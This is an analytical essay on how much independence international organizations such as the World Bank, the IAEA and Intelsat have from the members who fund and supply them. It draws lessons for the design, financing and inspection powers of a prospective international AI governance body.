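In the year to June 2026, IBRD earned $4.7 billion in loan interest after borrowing costs, nearly three times its net running costs of $1.6 billion. It charges no dues, so no member can stop the payroll by falling behind on them. The Trump administration requested no money for IBRD for 2027 because no capital increase was under way. IBRD still committed more than twice as much new lending in the three months to September 2026 as in the same months of 2025.

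Members still decide how IBRD uses each year's income, because its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, gives that decision to the Board of Governors, who are mostly finance ministers. Of the $2.3 billion left from the year to June 2026, about $1.1 billion went to reserves, $750 million to IDA and $500 million to a surplus account. A board of 25 executive directors, who also represent members, approves loans, policies and the staff budget. In *Statement by Scott Bessent* (2026), the US Treasury secretary welcomed the Bank's plan to hold its administrative budget flat in real terms and complained about staff pay, although IBRD pays its share of both from its earnings.

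Votes in these bodies depend largely on money. Members share 5.55% of IBRD's votes equally and receive the rest in proportion to their shares, according to the World Bank's *IBRD Percentage of Subscription by Country*. The United States holds 16.89% of the capital, which gives it 15.98% of the votes (0.9445 × 16.89% + 5.55% ÷ 189). A state with hardly any shares has about 0.03%. Amending the Articles takes 85% of the votes, so the United States has a veto that no other member has. An ordinary loan needs only half the votes, so the United States cannot block one alone.

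The United States also has an advantage in the choice of president. The executive directors select the president for a renewable five-year term, and every president so far has been an American nominated by the United States. President Biden nominated the current president, Ajay Banga, who took office in 2023. The Articles do not reserve the post for an American, so this influence depends on the other members continuing to accept it.

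Members regain some financial leverage when IBRD wants to grow faster than its retained earnings allow. Under the Articles, a capital increase needs three-quarters of the votes, and each government must then pay for its own new shares. In 2018 members approved an increase that was to bring in $7.5 billion of paid-in capital, and they had paid $7.2 billion of it by April 2026. Conditions attached to an increase can last longer than the payments. Bessent was still holding the International Finance Corporation, the Bank's arm for private-sector investment, to a pledge from the 2018 negotiations to make 40% of its new commitments in the poorest and most fragile countries.

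IBRD can also increase its lending without asking members for more money. In April 2023 its directors cut the minimum ratio of equity to loans from 20% to 19%, according to IBRD, and it has since fallen to 18%. On the $58.6 billion of equity that counted towards the ratio in March 2026, the two cuts together raise the lending limit from $293 billion to about $325 billion. This adds roughly three-quarters as much lending as the whole 2018 capital increase can support. The members' representatives had to approve the change, but no parliament had to approve any funding.

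The United States pays for its position too. If it declined to buy its portion of a future capital increase, its share of the votes would fall, and a drop of less than one percentage point would be enough to end its veto. In Emerson's terms, the United States depends on the Bank for something it wants and can get only by staying invested.

### The fund that has to be refilled

IDA has far less independence. By June 2025 it had an accumulated deficit of $71.9 billion, mainly because of grants and debt relief. IDA tells investors that its members' contributions compensate for these. Every three years, donors negotiate a replenishment, which sets how much they will give and what IDA will do with the money. Since 1960 they have committed $333 billion, including $64 billion from the United States.

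IBRD's profits could not replace IDA's donors. By December 2025, IDA had received formal commitments of $14.9 billion for the current round, just over 60% of members' total contributions. Those contributions therefore come to a little under $25 billion over three years, or about $8 billion a year. IBRD's latest transfer to IDA was $750 million, less than a tenth of that annual amount.

Conditions on IDA money can also affect IBRD, because the two lenders share staff and an administrative budget. A donor that demands a new rule on environmental assessment or public disclosure is asking the people who handle both lenders' loans to change how they work. A replenishment condition can therefore change policy for the whole Bank, whereas a WHO donor's earmark controls one project.

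The US Congress used this leverage in an environmental dispute. In the 1980s campaigners objected to Bank loans for roads and dams that destroyed forests and displaced people, and they found allies in Congress. A 1989 law barred the American executive director from supporting projects with serious environmental effects unless an assessment had been available for 120 days before the vote. In 1993 a congressional subcommittee withheld part of the authorization for IDA while it pressed for more openness and an independent body to hear complaints. The Bank's directors created that body, the Inspection Panel, that September.

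Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, asked how an organization could resist its members for years and then reform. In their model, delegation to the Bank is complicated because many governments share control of it and instructions pass down a long chain, from voters to legislatures, finance ministries, executive directors, managers and finally the staff who design loans. At each link, someone can ignore or reinterpret the instructions. To test the model, they followed several institutional reforms and looked for changes in the kinds of projects the Bank financed from 1980 to 2000.

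They found that members could bring the Bank back towards their wishes, but that American displeasure alone was not enough. Early reforms had limited effect. The loan portfolio moved towards environmental projects after enough members agreed on what they wanted and changed the Bank's staffing, monitoring and procedures to match. On this account, the threat to IDA's funding put reform on the agenda, and a coalition of members carried it through. The comparison over time cannot fully separate the effects of the reforms from those of other changes in those years. The 1992 Rio Earth Summit, for example, may have led borrowing governments to ask for more environmental loans anyway.

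Tamar Gutner, in *World Bank Environmental Reform* (2005), also favoured principal–agent theory but questioned how new the model was and criticized the methods and data. Gutner's more basic objection was that formal reform did not determine what the Bank did in practice. New departments, assessment rules and loans with environmental labels are easy to count, but it is harder to find out whether an ordinary road or power loan does less damage than it would have before. The Bank's own evaluators had concluded in 2001 that environmental concerns were still not part of its routine work. In related research, Gutner argued that members had asked for conflicting things, such as lending for rapid growth and protecting the environment. If so, some apparent disobedience by staff stemmed from the members' own instructions.

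Nielson and Tierney (2005), in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*, defended their contribution and offered ways to answer the research questions Gutner had raised. Both sides could be right about different parts of the process, since members can control an organization's rules and still know little about how its staff apply them. A donor could likewise require an AI inspectorate to adopt a test for dangerous capabilities as a condition of replenishing its funds, and still be unable to tell how thoroughly the staff ran it.

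### From finance ministries to bond buyers and rating agencies

IBRD now depends on investors instead of regular payments from its members. It sold $33.7 billion of medium- and long-term bonds in the nine months to March 2026. The buyers are spread across many countries and types of institution, so no single buyer can impose demands on it simply by refusing to buy. Even a general refusal would not hurt IBRD immediately, because it held $97 billion of investments in June 2026, equal to more than two years of bond sales at that pace.

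Rating agencies are in a stronger position, although they lend nothing, because many investors use their grades to decide what they may hold and what interest to ask for. The major agencies give IBRD their top grade, triple-A. If a downgrade raised its borrowing costs by a quarter of a percentage point, IBRD would pay about $770 million more a year once it had refinanced all $309 billion of its debt. That is a third of its income in the latest financial year. IBRD bases its loan rates on its own borrowing costs, so its borrowers would bear much of the increase, and some might go elsewhere.

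A rating agency therefore has some influence over the Bank even when it makes no demands, because managers and directors will hesitate to adopt a policy that might lower IBRD's rating. Chris Humphrey's *He Who Pays the Piper Calls the Tune* (2017), a study of rating agencies and development banks, argued that the agencies' methods undervalued the banks' financial strength and so held back their lending. IBRD kept its triple-A rating after the recent cuts in its minimum ratio, which is evidence that this pressure has limits.

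The Bank's credit rating also depends partly on its members. IBRD attributes its financial strength in part to shareholders' capital backing, and the $308 billion of callable capital they have promised is about equal to its debt. Rating agencies differ in how much weight they give this guarantee, and they also consider the Bank's reserves and repayment record. Still, investors lend partly because of promises from the same governments whose cash the Bank no longer needs. The United States accounts for $52 billion of those promises. It could not cancel them immediately by leaving, because under the Articles a former member remains liable for loans made while it belonged. But doubts about its support for future lending could affect investors much sooner.

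An AI body might use callable capital in the same way to borrow for data centres, which governments would like because it costs them little at first. Governments repay IBRD over as long as 35 years, and most repay reliably, whereas AI chips can lose much of their value in a few years and an AI body would have no repayment record. Its creditors would therefore probably rely more heavily than IBRD's on the members' guarantees, which would be their main security. The members would keep that leverage for as long as the body needed to borrow.

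IBRD also depends on its borrowers, especially governments that borrow a lot and repay on time. BSS's *World Bank confirms plan to phase out China lending by 2031* (2026) reported that the Bank confirmed the plan on 23 July 2026. In Eco-Business' *World Bank’s China exit could lead to ‘shrinking balance sheet’*, the green finance specialist Christoph Nedopil Wang warned that losing such a reliable borrower could leave the Bank smaller. President Trump had demanded an end to this lending in his first term, but China had also grown richer and its borrowing had been falling for years, so the decision is weak evidence of American control. But it shows how members could reduce the Bank's own income. Bessent also wants other relatively rich borrowers to "graduate" from IBRD, and these are often the ones most likely to pay their interest.

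### The climate target that most directors wanted

A decision of June 2026 is a better test of whether members still control the Bank. In late 2023 Banga announced that 45% of the Bank's financing would go to projects with climate benefits, replacing the 35% target in its Climate Change Action Plan. The plan had been extended by a year and was due to expire on 30 June 2026. In his April statement Bessent called for "jettisoning" the 45% target and welcomed the coming end of the whole plan.

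In 2025, 19 of the World Bank's 25 executive directors signed a joint statement supporting both a climate action plan and a climate finance target, according to *How will the World Bank’s abandoned finance goal affect climate action?* (Gabbatiss, 2026). The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait declined to sign, and Japan and India abstained. In May 2026, directors representing nearly 100 borrowing countries sent a letter asking for another one-year extension of the plan and an independent evaluation, according to *World Bank’s Climate Change Action Plan extended despite US pressure* (Bretton Woods Project, 2026). Russia and Saudi Arabia signed the letter, although both reportedly backed the American call to drop the target.

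On 29 June the World Bank (2026) announced that it would extend the plan, have its evaluation group review it and drop the 45% and 35% targets. It presented the change as part of a move from measuring inputs to outcomes. But people who knew about the negotiations told Schonhardt (2026, *World Bank drops climate finance target amid US pressure*) that the United States had insisted on dropping the target, which other countries supported. Clemence Landers of the Center for Global Development, a research group, told Schonhardt that the Bank was "doing its level best to not rankle its largest shareholder".

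The directors who did not sign the 2025 statement held well under half of the votes, so votes alone do not explain the result. The deadline probably helped the United States, which wanted the plan to lapse. That would happen if the board did nothing, so the other members had to offer something to prevent it. Jenny Chapman, the British development minister, called the result a compromise and told Parliament that it had not been clear the plan would survive. The next IDA negotiations were also due to start in December, and the administration had requested only $887 million for IDA for 2027, which would be the lowest American contribution in more than 20 years if Congress agrees. The Bank therefore had an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel with the administration, though no public evidence shows that the administration offered more money in return for dropping the target.

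The other members did best where they had written their wishes into a funding agreement. IDA keeps its own 45% target until 2028 because the target is part of the current replenishment. The report on that replenishment also committed the Bank to develop a successor to the climate plan, which gave the plan's supporters an argument against letting it lapse. Joe Thwaites of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told Gabbatiss that if the Bank gave in to one shareholder, the others could "take their money elsewhere".

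It is uncertain how much the United States gained in practice. Climate projects already made up 48% of the Bank's financing in 2025, and the Bank will keep reporting the figure. According to The Economist's *The World Bank has ditched its climate targets* (2026), some people at the Bank think its portfolio will not change, because staff could present climate projects as ordinary development loans. Gutner's objection applies again, because this time the United States may have won a change in policy without a change in lending.

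Even so, the Bank conceded more to the United States than the WHO did, although the WHO needed American money far more. The Bank gave up little, since it had already met the numerical target it dropped. But the United States also stayed in the Bank, where it could still vote, nominate the president and negotiate its IDA contributions, so the Bank, unlike the WHO, had something to gain by complying.

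### A tax without crisis powers

The European Coal and Steel Community came closer than the Bank to having a tax of its own. Six states founded it in the early 1950s, and its executive, the High Authority, collected a levy directly from coal and steel companies. No national parliament had to approve the money each year. In the late 1950s, cheap oil and imported coal left European mines with large unsold stocks. The High Authority wanted to limit imports and to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it set production quotas. The treaty required the consent of the Council, where the member governments sat. The Council refused in May 1959, so the High Authority could not impose its plan, even though it still had its levy.

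Its problem was a lack of legal authority, which more revenue could not have supplied. An AI body funded by selling AI services would face the same limit if its treaty let it halt a dangerous training run only with its members' consent.

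## The International Atomic Energy Agency: information, expertise and access

The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also expected it to earn much of its own income. The agency began work in Vienna in 1957 to spread civil nuclear technology and to check that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Brown (2009), in *Measuring Delegation*, reports that the negotiators expected members to pay very little, because the agency would profit from owning nuclear facilities and lending out fissile material. It never received the resources to do this. Exporting states sold reactors and fuel directly, made inspection a condition of the sale and gave the agency the job of inspecting.

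The agency therefore ended up checking how others used a strategic technology that it might have supplied itself. This work depends more on information than on money, and most of that information belongs to the states under inspection. Since 1970 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

### What inspectors need, and who can withhold it

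Inspection starts with bookkeeping. Suppose a plant declares 1,000 kg of uranium in January, then receives 400 kg and ships 350 kg. In December inspectors should find 1,050 kg. If they find 1,030 kg, either 20 kg is missing or a measurement is wrong. To make this comparison, inspectors need both the plant's declaration and entry to the plant. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

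Checking a state's records cannot reveal material it never declared, so inspectors look for secret work by wiping surfaces with cloths and sending the dust to a laboratory. The mix of uranium isotopes in a single particle can show that someone handled enriched uranium there years ago. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which most reactors need in small proportions and bombs in large ones. Crisis Group, which monitors conflicts, recorded that in 2020 Iran let inspectors take samples at one of two suspect sites and agreed to a visit to the other. Uranium traces from undeclared sites later became central to the agency's case against Iran.

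The agency relies on sources of information that different parties control. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

| Input | Who controls it | Effect of withholding it |
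|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The inspected state | Inspectors have no figures to check |
| Entry, cameras and seals | The inspected state, which can also reject individual inspectors | The record breaks, and later visits may not repair it |
| Environmental samples | The inspected state, until inspectors have taken them | Secret work is harder to detect |
| Laboratory work | The agency and a network of laboratories in member states | Results take longer while other laboratories take over |
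| Satellite images | Mostly private companies, under government licences | The agency buys elsewhere or loses sight of a site |
| Intelligence | Members with intelligence services | The agency may not know where to look |

The agency can find another laboratory or another seller of images. But only the inspected state can open its sites peacefully, so R, the time needed to find a replacement, has no limit. A legal right to enter does not change this. Since the early 1970s the agency has been able to demand a "special inspection" at any place in a state with a full NPT agreement. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, the country refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

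The agency has come closer to owning its expertise than any other resource. Members lend it experts and equipment free of charge, and Brown found that their recorded voluntary contributions exceeded a fifth of dues in 11 different years. But staff on loan from governments never made up a third of its staff, and in the mid-1990s the Board of Governors, the group of members that oversees the agency, ended governments' veto over the hiring of their own nationals.

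### How much states have delegated, on paper

Brown tried to measure how much states delegate to an organization, using an index with ten components in three groups. The first group covers the organization's powers to propose rules, monitor, judge compliance and punish. The second covers its autonomy, including who chooses its staff, where it may get money and how many members must agree to change its course. The third covers its resources, with one point for every 1,000 staff and a further score for its budget as a share of world output. Brown adds the groups together in the belief that a broad mandate means little if the organization lacks the means or the freedom to carry it out.

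Brown's component scores for the IAEA add up to 16.85 in 1958 and 28.65 in 1998, though the totals in the article's text are about a point lower. Of the 11.8 points gained, five came from stronger powers to monitor and judge compliance, three from a larger part in writing the rules, 3.3 from staff and money, and only half a point from autonomy. The score for punishment stayed at 2 out of 5, so states mostly let the agency find out more without giving it much more power to act on its findings.

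The International Monetary Fund had a similar total, 27.46, in 2005. It scored 2 out of 7 for monitoring, compared with the IAEA's 5, but its budget score was almost three times the IAEA's. The Fund can refuse a loan to a government that hides its accounts, whereas the IAEA has little to refuse a government. Bodies with similar totals can therefore depend on their members in very different ways.

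Brown also tested the claim that international organizations grow when their most powerful members are strong. The IAEA's score was higher in years when the United States had a smaller share of world power. However, the American share gradually fell while the agency grew over the same decades, and Brown acknowledges that some results depend on how one controls for time.

The index has a more serious limit as a guide to leverage. The agency's score rose by one point in 1998 for both its new unit for analysing intelligence and the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access at short notice. A state that stopped applying the protocol would therefore lower the score by one point at most, even if inspectors could no longer look for secret plants in that state.

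### Authority that members did not grant

*Rules for the World* (2004), by Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, argues that delegation is only one source of an international organization's authority, meaning its ability to get others to defer to its judgement. An organization may also have moral authority, because it appears to serve a shared principle, and expert authority, because its staff know things that others need to know. Being a bureaucracy adds to both, since people tend to trust a body that follows impersonal rules. All this depends on a reputation for impartiality, although Barnett and Finnemore did not think that such organizations really are neutral, since technical rules contain choices about values.

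In Emerson's terms, this authority gives states a reason to depend on the agency. A government that accuses its rival of building a bomb needs evidence from a source that other governments believe, and its own intelligence service cannot be that source, however good it is. If Barnett and Finnemore are right, the agency's findings should affect what governments do even when a powerful member rejects them, and a state that no longer thinks the agency impartial should become less willing to cooperate with it.

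### Iraq, 2002–2003

The agency had already damaged its reputation once by failing to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme that Iraq ran alongside its declared activities. Inspectors discovered the programme after the Gulf War of 1991 and spent years dismantling it, but left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. They returned in November 2002, after the UN Security Council had demanded unrestricted access for them and the United States had begun to prepare an invasion.

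The US government maintained that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. It cited reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, and it pointed to high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which it said were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors visited factories, read purchase records and interviewed engineers, and found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. They asked for the evidence on Niger in December 2002 and received copies of the documents in February 2003. They needed only an internet search to find that one letter carried the name of a minister who had left office years before its date.

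On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. He added that 218 inspections at 141 sites had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Nine days later the American vice president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and recalled what the agency had missed in Iraq before. The invasion began on 20 March. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and found no concerted effort to restart it.

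Although the United States was the agency's largest contributor, it could not get the finding on Iraq's nuclear programme changed. Hawkins and colleagues thought the weapons inspectors in Iraq had little autonomy, but pressure from member states failed on the nuclear question. In 2005 the United States also tried to deny ElBaradei a third term and gave way when it found too little support on the Board.

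The effect on other governments is harder to judge. France, Germany and Russia cited the progress of inspections when they opposed a second resolution to authorize force, and the resolution's sponsors withdrew it for lack of votes. But all three governments had other reasons to oppose the war. The agency may have made it harder for the United States to win approval for an invasion, but it didn't prevent one.

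The inspectors needed access as well as expertise to reach their finding. Iraq had kept inspectors out for almost four years and readmitted them under threat of attack. The United States supplied much of that pressure, which opened the sites where inspectors found evidence against American claims.

### Iran, 2021–2026

In 2015 Iran accepted extra monitoring in an agreement with six powers, in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and giving early notice of new facilities, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, so it can no longer say how many centrifuges Iran has.

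At first Iran kept some cameras running but withheld the recordings, which gave it something to trade. In September 2021 Western powers dropped plans for a Board resolution against Iran after it agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. When the Board did rebuke Iran in June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras. In September 2023 it barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it.

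On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to IAEA (2025). But UN sanctions had come back into force in late September. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported that Iran had said it would suspend the arrangement in response. Iran ended it on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again.

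Since then Iran has let inspectors into only one of its 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and again in mid-September. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Board had put off the referral at five earlier meetings to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The referral did not reopen the other sites, and at the Security Council in October Rafael Grossi, the current director general, asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

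In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to let inspectors return and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

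The most dangerous gap in the agency's knowledge concerns 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of it before the first attacks. Its guidelines call for monthly checks, but it has made none for 17 months. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this material, but not what the vehicles carried. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. Under the early-notice rule that Iran abandoned in 2021, Iran should have told the agency about the plant when it decided to build it.

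The agency still has its expertise and much of its reputation. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), a Board resolution of 10 June, commended the agency's "professional, independent and impartial efforts". The September referral passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Only 19 members had voted for the original finding in June 2025, although some of the Board's members change every year.

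Iran disputes the agency's impartiality, and justified suspending cooperation partly by the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Grossi had told the Board that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, but he did not condemn Israel or the United States in the way Iran wanted. This fits Barnett and Finnemore's argument that states' cooperation depends on an organization seeming impartial. However, Iran had been cutting access since 2021, long before it made this complaint, so the complaint may be more of a justification than a cause.

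Force also had opposite effects in the two countries. Iraq readmitted inspectors because doing so might avert an invasion. Iran had already suffered two rounds of attacks and could reasonably doubt that opening its sites would prevent a third. It also feared that information from inspections would leak, and protested to the agency when the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

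The Bushehr nuclear plant suggests that a supplier can also secure access for inspectors. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on Iran, says Iran allows inspections there because Russia insists on them. Russia supplies the plant's fuel, so it can withhold something Iran needs. The plant also contains little that Iran would want to hide, which may be why Iran agreed. Some AI proposals would likewise make access to chips depend on accepting inspection.

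### What an AI inspectorate would still have to ask for

The conclusions about AI here are inferences from these cases, except for technical points taken from *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

A body with its own frontier AI could use it for much of the IAEA's desk work, such as reading purchase records in any language, comparing satellite images every day and checking documents like the Niger letters in minutes. It would then need fewer experts on loan and might depend less on members' intelligence. But faster analysis would have saved little time on the Niger letters, because the agency waited weeks to receive them and then discredited them very quickly.

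Anyone can pay to use a released AI model and test it for dangerous abilities. This would give AI inspectors one advantage over nuclear inspectors, who cannot buy a sample of a state's uranium. However, the developer could close the inspectors' account, and inspectors could not buy access to a model that a company keeps for its own use.

The Scientific Advisory Board lists several things inspectors could verify now or in the near future: how much compute a developer has, where it is, how it is divided between training and running models, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety procedures. Satellites can help locate large data centres. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so its records and those of its customers could help inspectors trace new chips. A developer could still avoid such tracking by renting machines in another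 country.

Finding out what the machines are doing is harder. Suppose a company says its 100-megawatt data centre uses 30 megawatts for training and 70 for serving customers. A tamper-detecting power meter could confirm the total but not the split. A monitor on the connections between chips would help, because large training runs usually involve heavy traffic between them, but neither device can show what the chips are computing. To learn that, inspectors need the company's logs or access to its machines. They also need permission to install either device.

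Inspectors also need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Some recent chips have a security feature that lets both sides run an agreed test without the inspectors seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions. The Scientific Advisory Board warns that this feature is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state. It also notes that current methods cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings, and that even developers find many of their models' properties hard to verify. Better AI might help most with this problem, but the inspectorate would still need access to the model.

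Cloud companies could provide a second source of information. In one scheme the brief describes, a developer tells its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute checks that it has done so before granting access. The inspectorate would then depend less on developers' honesty, but it would also depend on cloud companies. The check would be weak where one company is both developer and cloud provider, as Google is. Chips that report on their own use could replace some visits, but chip makers would have to build them and states would have to trust them. Expert opinion on such a system ranges from an estimate of two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that it is totally impossible.

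An AI body that trained its own frontier models might find access harder to get than the IAEA does. It would compete with the companies it inspected, and they could fear for their trade secrets much as Iran fears leaks about its nuclear sites. Separate staff for inspection and development might reassure them, but the body would still have a commercial interest in what its inspectors learned.

Relying on AI for analysis could also weaken the body's expert authority. Any government could look up when Niger's minister had left office. But if a finding rested on an AI system's judgement that outsiders could not retrace, a state that disliked the finding could reject it, and other governments would have no good way to decide who was right.

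## Intelsat: owning a strategic technology while others built and launched it

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned its satellites, whereas the IAEA never received the nuclear facilities that its founders expected it to own. From 1965 Intelsat's satellites carried telephone calls and television between continents, and the telephone companies and ministries that used them paid for the service. But American companies built the satellites, NASA launched them, and another American company, Comsat, managed the system.

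Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a historical report by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recommends early Intelsat as a model for building AGI. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, and more cheaply. Intelsat's history is also a good test of how much independence an organization gains by owning a technology it cannot make.

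### How members paid and voted

The United States could have built a satellite system alone. In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all American international calls, told regulators that it planned one. The Kennedy administration preferred an international system because it wanted a quick success in the space race and coverage of poor countries, which AT&T had little commercial reason to serve. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to set up the system with other countries. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. European governments considered building a rival system, found that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc instead. They signed interim agreements in August 1964 with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia.

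Each member's quota fixed its share of costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. Comsat, which signed for the United States, received 61%, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Europe as a whole 30.5%.

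Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so Comsat could make them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, types of satellite and large contracts, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 at the start. Comsat could block any of these, because everyone else together had only 39. The Europeans could also block them by voting together, since Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes to add to Comsat's. For some early decisions, however, the required margin fell to 8.5 votes after 60 days, so Europe could only delay them.

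New members could take up to 17% of the votes in total, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.6% (0.83 × 61%). By about 1971 it was 52%. Forethought notes that members made most decisions unanimously, but this is weak evidence of equal influence because everyone knew how a vote would end.

In exchange for this control, the United States promised to negotiate permanent agreements later, when all sides expected the American technical lead to have shrunk. The American negotiators accepted less influence later because they wanted to settle the basic design of the system while they still had the stronger bargaining position.

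Revenue from users didn't make Intelsat as independent as the World Bank's lending arm. The Bank keeps much of its income, whereas Intelsat's came mostly from its members and largely returned to them. Intelsat could keep reserves, but the interim rules required it to distribute the rest to its members. Suppose a year's charges came to $30 million, of which $10 million covered running costs and $20 million repaid members' capital with a return. A member with 10% of the use and 10% of the investment would pay $3 million and get $2 million back, so its net cost would be $1 million, a tenth of the running costs. If it had invested only 5%, it would get $1 million back and its net cost would be $2 million.

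### What Intelsat needed from others

Members had little leverage from withholding the capital they had promised. They expected the system to cost $200 million, of which Comsat owed $122 million. A member that paid late owed 6% interest and lost its rights after three months. If the system cost more than expected, no member had to contribute more, but others could cover an unwilling member's share of the extra cost, which would reduce that member's quota accordingly.

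American manufacturers supplied almost all the early satellites. The CIA intelligence memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) put the share of procurement outside the United States at zero for the first generation of satellites, 3% for the second, 6% for the third and 28–37% for the fourth. The interim agreements required Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among members only when bids were comparable. Few European companies could yet make a comparable bid. By about 1971 the United States had supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital and received 92% of its spending.

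NASA was still launching the satellites in 1971, "for COMSAT as manager for INTELSAT", according to a COMSAT newsletter. Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts free of charge within the system. A European company could therefore learn to build satellites through Intelsat, but the agreements excluded anything to do with launchers.

An embargo on launches would have left Intelsat short of capacity before it stopped the service entirely, because satellites already in orbit would have kept working. The first satellite was designed to last 18 months and the fourth generation seven years. But the United States had no reason to impose an embargo on an organization that its own company dominated. Instead, it used its control of launches against members that wanted satellites outside Intelsat.

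Comsat was both Intelsat's manager and one of its members. It prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, evaluated bids and signed the contracts. The members' committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, but it relied on Comsat's evaluation, and Comsat cast the largest vote on its own recommendation. Other members objected that Comsat kept too much research in its own laboratories. Under pressure from them, the share of research money going to outside contractors rose from 13% in 1968 to 50% in 1972. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States". In principal–agent terms, one of the principals was also the agent, and the others had few people of their own who could check its work.

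Finally, Intelsat needed access to each country's telephone network. Its satellites were useless without earth stations, which the members owned, and in most countries a state telephone monopoly decided whether calls would go by satellite or cable. Even American calls depended partly on AT&T, which had cables of its own. The US government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new cables wherever either would do. Intelsat could not have obtained this access elsewhere, because each monopoly controlled the connection to its own country's callers.

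### The permanent agreements of 1973

Negotiations on a permanent arrangement began in 1969, and the resulting treaty took effect in February 1973. The treaty, which the United Nations published in 1981 as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, made Intelsat the owner of the satellites, which its members had previously owned jointly. Each member's investment share was now based on its actual use of the system.

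The treaty also ended the American veto. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. A decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their weight. With 40%, the United States could block the first route, but it needed three other governors to help it block the second. An Assembly gave each state one vote, but on most policy questions it could only make recommendations.

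Comsat remained the manager under a six-year contract. Until a director general took over, Intelsat's secretary general could observe major contract negotiations but had no authority to take part in them or to supervise Comsat. In 1979, Intelsat's own managers, who answered to the whole board, replaced Comsat's. The treaty still required the director general to contract out technical and operational work as far as practicable.

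Another dispute concerned satellites outside Intelsat. Under Article XIV, members that wanted their own international system had to consult the Assembly, which advised whether the system would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. They could ignore the advice without penalty if they could find someone to launch their satellites.

### Symphonie and the European rocket

France and West Germany had agreed in June 1967 to build two Symphonie communications satellites. According to the CIA, they hoped to win more of Intelsat's contracts and to keep Europe from having a minor role in satellite communications. They planned to launch them on Europa II, a European rocket that had not yet flown, but in 1968 they also asked NASA for launches.

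American policy since 1965 had been to refuse help to foreign communications satellites that did not fit Intelsat's rules. *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management to the American official preparing the negotiations, explained why. It said that the countries with the most traffic were the most likely to build their own systems, which would put their needs ahead of those of smaller countries. It called launches "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments" to Intelsat.

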